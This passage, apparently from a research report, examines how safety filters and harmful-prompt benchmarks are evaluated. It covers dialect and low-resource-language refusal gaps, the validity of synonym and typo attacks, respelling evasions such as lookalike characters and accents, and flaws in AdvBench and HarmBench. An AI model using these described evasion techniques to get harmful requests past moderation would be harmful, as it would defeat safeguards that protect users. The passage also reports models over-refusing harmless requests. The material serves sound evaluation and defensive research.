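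Dialect seems to matter less for refusals. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged the people who had written certain tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 42% of tweets in AAE and 39% of those in standard English, usually on the ground that it should not profile individuals. Two other models almost never refused. Training meant to make the Llama model fairer cut its refusals to 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap shrank slightly in percentage points, but the rate for AAE became nearly twice the rate for standard English. The training can therefore look like a success if a vendor reports the difference between the rates, or a failure if it reports their ratio.

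Non-native English has a clearer effect on answer quality. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected over 12,000 annotations from 124 people and found differences between the answers that native and non-native speakers received. Answers to non-native speakers got even worse when the model detected or was told that the user was not a native speaker.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to find out which features of non-native English lead models to give worse answers. They made 190,911 variants of real users' writing-related prompts and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy misspellings into their answers, but they mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality. Answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent. Many robustness benchmarks imitate imperfect writing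 by changing letters. A model could pass such a test and still handle non-native English poorly, because spelling is only a small part of how it differs from native English.

### Lower-resource languages

Researchers call a language low-resource when little text or few tools exist for training models in it, even if millions of people speak it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that work on multilingual safety still relies heavily on English-centred datasets. Developers who train and test mostly in English can easily miss failures in other languages.

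*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, both in English and in Somali translations that a native speaker had verified. The models refused between 83 and 100 of the English requests but between 5 and 60 of the Somali ones. This drop in refusals is a poor measure of how much safety was lost, because the models complied with only 4 to 12 of the Somali requests. Most of the replies that neither refused nor complied were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

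How a tester counts such replies can reverse the conclusion. One model, Aya-23-8B, refused 5 Somali requests, complied with 4 and gave unclear replies to the other 91. Counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack gives an ASR of 95%, while counting only compliance gives 4%, which is lower than the model's 17% in English. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Aya refused 34% of them and gave a helpful answer to 2%, so its low rate of compliance with harmful requests is due more to poor Somali than to caution.

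Poor command of the language doesn't explain every failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages while continuing to answer harmless ones. Even when the models failed to refuse, their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The models seem to have detected the harm in those cases, so Dahir's explanation would not account for those failures.

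In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested chat models and guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Guard models are classifiers built to screen prompts and replies, much like the company's filter. Nearly half of them had an F1 score of 53.1% or less at telling safe from unsafe prompts. Some, including the Llama Guard family, mostly missed harmful prompts, while others mostly flagged safe ones. General-purpose chat models did better, and those from the large commercial developers made few errors of either kind.

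The strongest chat models have also closed most of the gap in their own replies. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated GPT-5.6 Luna's handling of safety at 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Sol and Luna come from the same developer, which may have raised Luna's scores. Azime and colleagues also found that many replies withheld help only because they were garbled, and warn that testing only for refusals can overestimate safety in these languages.

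AfriGuard represents African users much better than a translated American list does, but African writers originated few of its sentences. The chat model Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Such text probably contains less slang and language mixing than real messages. Azime and colleagues also trained a small guard model that rivals far larger ones on this test. The model's training data came from the same process, so some of that success may depend on artifacts of the kind Fomin found in pooled prompt datasets.

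### How hardening a filter can block innocent people

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that missed attacks and wrongful blocking often have the same cause, which is that the system judges a message by its wording and not by what it does. Vendors naturally respond to missed attacks in a test by making the filter more sensitive. If the paper is right, this doesn't help the filter tell attacks from harmless messages, so it will catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

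The filter might, for example, score each message from 0 to 1 and block anything above 0.5. If harmful messages in group B's language typically score 0.45 and harmless ones 0.35, the filter misses most attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks most of those attacks, but also most of the harmless messages. In group A's language, where harmful messages score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, the change makes no difference.

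In a less extreme example, also with invented figures, the company receives 4,000 messages a day in group B's language, and 1% of them are harmful.

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 62% of 40, or about 25 | 75% of 40, or 30 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 4% of 3,960, or about 158 | 12% of 3,960, or about 475 |

Robust accuracy for group B has risen by 13 points on a benchmark of harmful messages. In use, the filter stops about five more harmful messages a day and blocks about 317 more innocent ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what the harmful messages could do, but the vendor's score doesn't count the innocent messages blocked.

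Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They used published sets of hateful and harmless statements, many of which share the same words. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished hateful from harmless statements less well than individual native speakers did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. One system missed hateful statements most often in the same language in which it most often flagged harmless ones.

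Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, and the study doesn't test whether a system that judges behaviour would do better. The measured failures don't depend on whether it would. They also point to a problem with fairness reports that count only wrongful blocking. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language will block almost nobody who writes in it, so the language it handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A company using a filter needs to know, for each language, how often it wrongly blocks messages and how often it misses harmful ones.

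### Is disagreement between annotators an error?

Both error rates depend on labels, and annotators often disagree. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish disagreement caused by carelessness or vague instructions, which better procedures can largely fix, from legitimate disagreement, where people interpret a text differently for good reasons. They ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that it does. Differences between dialects can also cause legitimate disagreement.

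Benchmark makers can discard items that annotators disagree on, or keep them and record how the votes split. Discarding them makes scores easier to interpret, and a filter has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway. But it can also remove the text needed to test how a filter treats subgroups. Suppose that nine of ten annotators find a greeting offensive, and the tenth recognises it as friendly because only she speaks the dialect. A majority vote labels it offensive, so the benchmark rewards a filter for blocking it. If the makers discard the item, the benchmark can't detect the wrongful blocking. Santy and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's label, so that others can see who disagreed.

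The evidence suggests that annotators disagree partly because some lack information and partly because their values differ. Sap's crowdworkers were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when the task included its likely dialect, which suggests that some workers without this information had misread the tweet. In Chen and Lee's data, however, women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they did not perceive more toxicity. More context would probably not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what a platform should do with a toxic comment.

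How to treat disagreement between annotators depends on the claim. If a company's policy forbids requests for phishing messages, an annotator who lets one through has probably made a mistake, and a corrected label is better than a split vote. But if the policy forbids "offensive" messages, somebody has to decide whose sense of offence counts, and researchers who average the votes make that decision without disclosing it.

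Keeping annotators' disagreement in the data costs more because each example needs several annotations. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of 500,000 examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. A company testing one filter needs far less data. At their minimum of 45 seconds per judgement, ten annotations for each of 2,000 messages would take 250 hours and cost $3,750. It will probably be harder to find ten people who know the dialect well.

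### When subgroup samples are too small

The practical objection to reporting results by group is that each group may have too few items. If 5% of a 1,000-item benchmark is in group B's language, group B has 50 items. If the filter gets 31 of them right, its score is 62%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%. Dividing those items among AdvGLUE's 14 attack methods would leave three or four for each. NLPositionality has the same problem. Its highest correlation between Dynahate's labels and the judgements of any region's residents, 0.77 for West and South Asia, is based on just 21 judgements.

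Chance alone produces a gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Suppose a filter has a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten languages. Its best and worst scores will differ by about 17 points on average with 50 test items per language, and by about 4 points with 1,000. A large gap in a small test is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. Sabadin and colleagues show that the usual way of calculating a confidence interval for this gap is also unreliable.

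But the objection is to how makers choose their items, which they can change. A 1,000-item test with 500 items in each group's language would narrow group B's interval to about 58–66%. The company could then use its own value of $w$ in the formula for $R(w)$ to calculate the average for its own mix of messages, or for a different mix next year. The test would measure group A's score a little less precisely, which matters little when that score is 92%.

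This works for a few groups that the company names in advance. It becomes expensive with dozens of languages, and it can't cover dialects nobody thought to include. Groups also vary internally, as Santy and colleagues caution, so a handful of annotators can't represent everyone who shares their background. A small sample can still help the vendor find faults, because it can look for a common cause among the 19 of group B's 50 messages that got past the filter.

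## Are the altered texts in attack benchmarks valid and realistic?

The vendor's 85% also depends on the quality of the altered texts. If a program garbles a harmful message until it no longer contains a harmful request, letting it through is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error, which makes the filter look weaker than it is. Many attack programs also don't make the obvious changes that real evaders routinely make, and this makes a filter look stronger than it is.

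### How a synonym attack works

Most research on this question concerns attacks that replace words with synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual search, which starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly:

1. The program lists possible replacements for each word. They may come from WordNet (a database of English synonyms), from a numerical map that places related words close together, or from a language model's guesses about which words would fit.
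2. It ranks the words by how much each one affects the classifier's answer.
3. It replaces words in that order and discards any version that fails an automatic check of meaning or grammar.
4. It stops when a version changes the classifier's answer, or when no words are left to try.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put the condition for success in general terms. An altered version $x_{adv}$ of a text $x$ succeeds against a classifier $F$ if

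$$G(F,x_{adv}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x,x_{adv}) = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

where $G$ equals 1 if the altered text fools the classifier, and each $C_i$ equals 1 if the text meets a constraint, such as keeping the original's meaning. Checking $G$ is easy, because the program only has to run the classifier. Checking meaning is much harder.

Attacks on images largely avoid changing the correct label because their changes are too faint to see. Text has no real equivalent, since readers can see even a one-letter change. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made a BERT classifier label the sentence as positive. The sentence is still negative after that change, but replacing a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Lookalike characters from other alphabets come closest to an invisible change, but software can convert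 most of them back. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore separates attacks that try to preserve a text's appearance from those that try to preserve its meaning.

### Validity and realism

An altered text is valid if the original's correct label still applies to it, and realistic if someone would plausibly write it. Suppose an attack starts from the message "Tell me how to steal her password", which the filter should block.

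| Altered message | Valid? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me how to steal her passw0rd | Yes | Yes |
| Tell me how to purloin her watchword | Yes | No |
| Tell me how to reset my password | No | Yes |
| Tell me how to bargain her parole | No | No |

The last message is what a crude synonym program might produce, since a "steal" can be a bargain and "parole" is an old term for a password. A filter would be right to let through either of the last two messages, but a benchmark that copies the label from the original would count both as failures.

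Realistic changes can still be easy to notice. Readers can easily see the zero in "passw0rd", but people do write that way. Researchers have often tested whether readers notice an alteration, which doesn't show whether an evader would make it.

### How often do attacks spoil the text?

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that had been presented as preserving meaning. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning of the original text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues proposed. In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

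However, a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, so these ratings don't show how many examples were invalid. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested validity directly by having 378 people judge short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks that replace words. For each text, participants chose a positive or negative label and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table gives the results for six of the attacks.

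| Texts | Given the original's label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Participants gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The error rate varied widely between attacks. TextFooler's texts mostly kept their original label, despite mediocre ratings for preserving meaning, while people labelled the texts from CLARE and BAE hardly better than chance. Those two attacks take replacements from a language model, which tends to suggest words that fit the sentence whether or not they preserve its meaning. That may also be why readers suspected these texts of being altered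 less often than those from most other attacks.

The questionnaire told participants to expect altered texts, so they probably suspected more texts than ordinary readers would. Still, under the same instructions, they suspected altered texts almost three times as often as originals. The study covers only English reviews of up to 50 words.

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words to find the cause of such failures. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge" and "advocate", which match a different sense of the word. PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, doesn't distinguish between these senses. Of its 26,600 replacements in news items, about 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in the wrong one. Other sources of replacements did worse. A list of 30 candidates from the map of related words contained, on average, 0.22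 synonyms in the right sense, and a list from BERT contained even fewer.

These figures don't mean that 80% of PWWS's examples are invalid. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had and may have made mistakes, and a news item about football is usually still about football after a few clumsy substitutions. In Dyrmishi's study, people still labelled three-quarters of PWWS's altered reviews correctly.

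### Do stricter checks solve the problem?

One remedy is to make the attack program reject more bad substitutions. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, raising its thresholds for word and sentence similarity until people generally agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning, and adding a grammar checker. Against BERT classifiers on five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

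Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. This is a narrower claim than saying that BERT was robust all along and bad examples had hidden it, but it may still overstate BERT's robustness, because strict thresholds also discard good substitutions. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity threshold, the attack success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%, so the measured robustness depends heavily on how well that threshold separates good substitutions from bad ones.

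Chiang and Lee found that word similarity is often poor at distinguishing right-sense synonyms from other replacements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, which means it tends to rank "recommends" above "commend" as a replacement for "recommend". The grammar checker missed many of the resulting mistakes. When Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs per text, it reported about one error.

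The stricter attack therefore often did little more than change word endings. Its low success rate shows that BERT usually withstood a narrow attack, but is much weaker evidence about an evader who can reword a message freely. Whole-sentence similarity checks don't reliably detect changes in meaning, because replacing words with their antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms.

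The choice of constraints can also reverse a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search method. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's higher published rate had come from accepting worse substitutions. GeneticAttack did, however, need over 40 times as many queries.

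### What AdvGLUE's filtering removed

Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem in AdvGLUE by having people check the examples. They report that around 90% of the texts from existing attack algorithms either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. That figure covers eight automated attacks rather than all 14 methods in the benchmark, and most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator.

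A program first filtered the examples, keeping only those that fooled all three of the models used to generate them and, for word-level attacks, changed no more than 15% of the words. This removed 60–80% of the examples. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text. Wang and colleagues dropped 30–40% of these texts because fewer than four annotators agreed on a label, and another 20–30% because the annotators agreed on a label that differed from the original.

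With the midpoints of these ranges, 1,000 generated texts would fare as follows.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 700 | 300 |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 105 | 195 |
| Changed label | 75 | 120 |

Annotators would reject 180 of the 300 texts they saw. That 60% rejection rate is still damning for the attacks, but it is below 90%. Nobody knows how many of the other 700 texts were valid. Many were discarded only because they failed to fool a second or third model, which wouldn't matter to an evader with a single target.

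Filtering made the labels more reliable, but it also affects how to read the scores. BERT averaged 33.7 on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8 on the original tasks, and did worse than random guessing on every task. This is less surprising given that the automatic filter used another copy of BERT and two models built on RoBERTa. RoBERTa averaged 50.2. Neither DeBERTa nor ELECTRA was used in the selection, yet DeBERTa scored highest at 60.9 and ELECTRA averaged only 41.7, so similarity to the models used in the selection can't explain the whole ranking.

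The average also combines scores on altered texts with scores on questions that are simply hard. DeBERTa got 74.9% right on texts with typos but 22.8% on examples from ANLI, for which people wrote new sentences to fool a model. A company worried about misspelled messages would learn more from the typo score than from the average.

### Do attackers care whether anyone notices?

The criticism so far has been that attacks change too much. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers also forbid changes that real attackers would make. They grouped attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each group.

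| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks like ordinary input | Entering a guarded building in disguise, past a face-recognition camera |
| Anything with the required kind of content | Sending spam that still delivers its advertisement |
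| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues, writing mostly about images, argue that real attackers often don't need to hide their changes from people. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the stream to evade detection, so they don't mind if someone has cropped the picture. A spammer doesn't have to alter a message that a researcher picked at random, and can write a new one from scratch. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about text, and their ROCKET attack makes changes that any reader would notice.

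Dyrmishi and colleagues object that hate speech, phishing and fake news must still affect people after getting past the software. A phishing email in bizarre English may reach the inbox and fool nobody. This is a good reason to keep such texts intelligible and, for phishing, believable. It doesn't show that every change must go unnoticed, since a misspelled insult can hurt as much as a correctly spelled one.

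The company's filter screens messages to a chat assistant, so what matters is whether a language model can understand them. Someone trying to get instructions for stealing a password past the filter doesn't care how odd the request looks, as long as the assistant understands it. For this filter, an altered message should count if it still asks for something harmful and the assistant can understand the request, even if the grammar is wrong.

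Invalid examples and needless constraints can affect the same test. Suppose the filter blocks 100 harmful messages before any attack. A synonym program then gets altered versions of 40 of them through, but 15 of those versions no longer ask for anything harmful. An evader willing to use obvious misspellings gets another 35 through.

| How the company counts | Messages still blocked |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own count | 60 |
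| Without the 15 invalid successes | 75 |
| With obvious misspellings also allowed | 40 |

The benchmark's 60% is too low for the attack it is meant to measure. It is also too high for the evaders the company faces. Even the 75 is an upper limit, because the program stopped at its first success on each message and might have found a valid version if it had continued.

Letting a competent attacker change the text in more ways should never make the attacker less successful, because they can ignore the extra options. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a system appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. If a vendor's report contains such a result, the stronger attack probably wasn't run properly.

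### What people write when they evade moderation

Researchers can also collect the changes people make to words when they write online. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 600,000 respellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts and comments on news sites. Their system, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike, treats lookalike characters such as "o" and "0" as the same, and keeps spellings that differ from the original word by only a few characters. It finds forms such as "demokRATs", "dirrrty" and "mor0ns". People also break words with hyphens, as in "de-pres-sion".

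TextBugger, the typo attack in AdvGLUE, misspells words by rule and can turn "dumb" into "dub", which loses the insult. ANTHRO instead takes all its respellings from text that people wrote. Le and colleagues used both to respell offensive words, then looked for the results in real comments. Of TextBugger's respellings, 51.6% were in use on Reddit but only 7.1% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. For ANTHRO, the figures were 82.4% and 55.7%. The ANTHRO respellings missing from the news comments show that even a large collection can lack spellings people really use.

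Human respellings were not always the most damaging. Against BERT classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, ANTHRO succeeded 71–82% of the time and TextBugger 76–94%. The order changed when Le and colleagues first cleaned the text with software that removes accents, converts lookalike characters and corrects spelling. Averaged over BERT and RoBERTa, ANTHRO then succeeded 73.7% of the time and TextBugger 66.3%. (The paper's headline rates of about 83% and 91% belong to a hybrid that can use both kinds of respelling.)

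The VIPER attack, which adds accents to letters, fooled RoBERTa at least 99% of the time on raw text but at most 17% of the time once software had removed the accents. A vendor that tests its classifier without the cleaning step its product uses could badly understate the product's robustness.

Le and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective on 200 toxic comments. Its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they respelled a random quarter of the words the way people do, and to 0.82 when they respelled half. It fell to 0.12 under the hybrid attack, which searches for the most damaging respellings. Realistic changes alone reduced precision moderately, and most of the drop under the hybrid attack came from the search. An ordinary evader who sees only whether a comment was posted can't search nearly as efficiently.

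*NoisyHate* (2023) builds a benchmark for moderation models from text changes that people have written online, so testers can use it without running a search. In the published version, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) report that people also verified the changes, and that the changes differ in character from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier datasets. A classifier that copes with the older datasets may therefore still struggle with changes that people write.

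Both projects concern respelled words, and most of the tests use abusive comments. Someone asking a chat assistant for help with fraud may have no reason to write "mor0ns", and may use a code word or an innocent-sounding story instead.

### Why old examples reveal little about current models

AdvGLUE's automated examples are texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa in 2021. A newer model may fail on different texts, which nobody searched for when building the benchmark. If it passes, it lacks some of the older models' weaknesses, but it may have others that a new attack would find in minutes.

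Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order of moves matters. An attacker who goes second can study the finished defence, but a fixed benchmark puts the defender second, so the defender can collect examples from the attack and train on them. AdvGLUE's makers kept most of its examples hidden to make this harder, but the attack methods are public, and a developer can use them to generate similar texts to train on.

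Newer moderation systems can also fail in ways that older tests don't cover. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* describes attacks that use typography to make harmful words stand out to people within otherwise harmless text. It reports that moderation systems based on large language models can miss them.

Old examples are more relevant if the vendor's filter is a small classifier built on BERT or RoBERTa, as many still are. Even then, the vendor should rerun the attack programs on its current filter, because replaying texts that fooled another copy would miss weaknesses specific to this one. The new run should include the product's normal text cleaning and let the attacks use obvious misspellings. Someone should then read the messages that got through and discard any that no longer contain a harmful request.

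## Do harmful-prompt benchmarks resemble what attackers write?

Realism is also a problem for the lists of harmful requests that researchers use to test chat models. Suppose the vendor adds that its filter blocks 99% of the requests in AdvBench. The company then needs to know whether the harmful messages it receives resemble those requests.

### How a language model wrote AdvBench

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to measure how well an automated attack worked. They wrote 50 requests by hand and showed samples of them to a language model, which generated the rest. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) identifies the model as Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a version of the chat model Vicuna without safety training.

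Many later studies have used the AdvBench list as a standalone refusal test. One team used its 129 requests for working code, about a quarter of the list, to test coding models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious coding requests, points out that only AdvBench's makers judged whether its requests were harmful, and that they reported no measure of agreement between raters. It also calls the list "hand-curated", though a model generated most of it.

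Much of the duplication in AdvBench probably arose because a model wrote the prompts by imitating a few examples, and a model used this way tends to repeat itself. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts are requests for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after removing duplicates, so the list contains far fewer than 520 independent tests. A filter that missed only the bomb requests would fail on 4.6% of the prompts but only 1.7% of the behaviours.

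Some requests are for things an attacker is unlikely to want. One is for an eco-terrorism plan that would do significant environmental damage, even though eco-terrorists aim to protect the environment.

### What later benchmarks changed

Other lists had faults like AdvBench's. In one, Souly and colleagues found a request for a cancer diagnosis "based on these symptoms" that gives no symptoms. A third list includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should not have. Researchers who built later benchmarks therefore set rules for which requests to include. These rules made the results easier to interpret, but each also excluded requests that a real attacker might make.

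| Benchmark | Rule | Purpose | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Drop requests that people often make for innocent reasons | Refusing should clearly be right | Attacks that pass for ordinary professional questions |
| StrongREJECT | Keep only requests that the major providers' models already refuse | The request should clearly be forbidden | Harmful requests that get an answer without a jailbreak |
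| StrongREJECT | Keep only requests that a person could answer online within an hour | Graders can check the replies, and publishing them does little harm | Requests where a model's help would matter most |
| JailbreakBench | Keep only requests that a text reply can fulfil | Success should be possible | Misuse of systems that can act, for example by sending emails |

Many HarmBench requests are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine, which is almost the opposite of StrongREJECT's one-hour rule. One HarmBench author searched Google and found answers to 10 of 20 random AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests that come with background material. These samples are small, but the difference matters because people who can find an answer on Google have little reason to attack a chat model for it.

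The requests with background material also succeeded more often. When Mazeika and colleagues sent HarmBench's test requests unchanged to 29 models, the average success rate was 47% with background material and 24% without. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the rates were 52% and 11%. These models are old, and the two sets of requests differ in more than the background material, but a tester who had used only the plain requests would have thought GPT-4 much safer than it was.

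### Openly incriminating wording

In *Intent Laundering*, Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter listed the most common words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many were openly incriminating, such as "steal confidential information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that even attackers with minimal skill rarely write like this, because such wording easily triggers safeguards.

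They also measured how similar the requests within each benchmark are to one another. In AdvBench, 45% of requests are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% are almost exact copies at a threshold of 0.99. For comparison, they took samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the share of unique items at a looser threshold of 0.85.

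| Benchmark | Unique items | Unique items in a GSM8K sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench | 84% | 96.5% |

The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates AdvBench's duplication somewhat, because AdvBench's requests are single short sentences that often open in the same way, while a maths problem usually runs to several sentences with its own names and objects. But length can't explain why AdvBench has more duplication than HarmBench, which also consists mostly of short requests. Duplication is mainly a problem in AdvBench, though the complaint about wording applies to both benchmarks.

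Golchin and Wetter report that models refused far fewer requests once the obvious wording was removed. A high refusal rate on AdvBench may therefore partly reflect how well a model recognises certain words. Both researchers work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if customers distrusted free public datasets. Anyone can check the duplication, since the lists are public. The refusal result requires more trust, because it depends on the reworded requests being as harmful as the originals.

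Bluntly worded benchmark requests are reasonable when the attack being tested rewrites them, because the request is then only a goal and the attack supplies the disguise. But many attacks leave the request as it is and add something around it, such as a role-play or a string of characters, so a filter can still find the incriminating words. The blunt wording also matters when testers send the requests unchanged, as in the vendor's 99%. That figure measures how the filter handles people who say plainly what they want. The teenager who gives up after twenty tries may well start with a request like that, but a more careful attacker won't.

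### Requests that break no rule

Other benchmarks have the opposite fault and include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 questions that Chu and colleagues wrote for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Without a jailbreak, the tested models answered 31% to 52% of the questions, and in some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%. One of the questions is how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering it would not seem to break any of the policies on which Chu and colleagues based their categories.

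Chouldechova and colleagues then checked all ten questions in the "political activities" category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups.

| Would answering break the policy? | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly yes | 1 | How to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages |
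| Borderline | 7 | Whether the model can help build an AI system for lobbying |
| Clearly no | 2 | Whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate |

Most of the borderline questions ask whether the model can do a task but omit the details it would need. A model that replies "Yes, which campaign is this for?" has not produced any campaign material. One question doesn't mention politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question.

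Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well in this category, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a model that refused the one question that clearly violates the policy and answered the other nine would still have an attack success rate of 90%.

These verdicts are one team's judgement of one category, so they don't show that nine in ten benchmark prompts are mislabelled. They also depend on the policy, which OpenAI has since changed several times. A bank whose assistant isn't allowed to discuss politics could reasonably count all ten answers as violations. The company with the filter should therefore check a benchmark's requests against its own rules before accepting the score.

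Making benchmark prompts more realistic can make the responses harder to judge. Everyone agrees that a model should refuse an obviously harmful request, but a careful attacker would not word it that way. An innocently worded request may be realistic, but it is hard to say whether answering it is a failure. HarmBench's background material partly solves this problem by making the harm clear. For example, a request for a persuasive email sounds harmless until the tester adds a voter's profile and the false claim that the email should spread.

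### Ordinary chat and real attacks

Kaur compared benchmark prompts with queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public chat collection, but those queries were mostly ordinary ones rather than messages from attackers. The benchmark prompts had an average semantic similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the queries.

These averages would be nearly the same whether or not the benchmark resembled real attacks, because attacks are probably a small part of the traffic. Suppose 1% of the queries are attacks, and the benchmark's average similarity to the other 99% is 0.055. The overall average would be about 0.056 if the attacks resembled the benchmark as closely as its own prompts resemble one another, and about 0.054 if they had nothing in common with it.

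Kaur argues that building a large public collection of real attacks is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Kaur also describes AdvBench and HarmBench as partly redundant, but on the paper's measures of distance between whole collections, the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from ordinary chat. The better evidence for redundancy is therefore that HarmBench's makers borrowed from AdvBench.

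Smaller collections of real jailbreaks exist. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) uses 155 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, and from a research collection of jailbreaks found in the wild. Its tests combined 75 of these prompts with five harmful requests each, but the requests came from AdvBench rather than from real attackers. Such collections are better evidence of how people disguise requests than of what they ask for. They also over-represent jailbreaks that someone thought worth sharing.

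Published jailbreaks can also go out of date quickly. Mazeika and colleagues tested human-written jailbreaks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate fell from 24.7% on the June 2023 version to 3.1% on the November version. When they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 33.8%. OpenAI had probably trained the later version to resist jailbreaks that were already circulating. A tester who used only those jailbreaks would have concluded that the model had become much safer, although it answered more of the harmful requests sent without one.

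Souly and colleagues describe another collection, which contains 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from a model. Souly and colleagues did not treat it as a ready-made list of requests, because it consists of whole conversations and nobody had filtered it for vague or repeated questions. Whole conversations are closer than single requests to what an attacker does over time, but the crowdworkers were taking part in a study and may have had different goals from real attackers.

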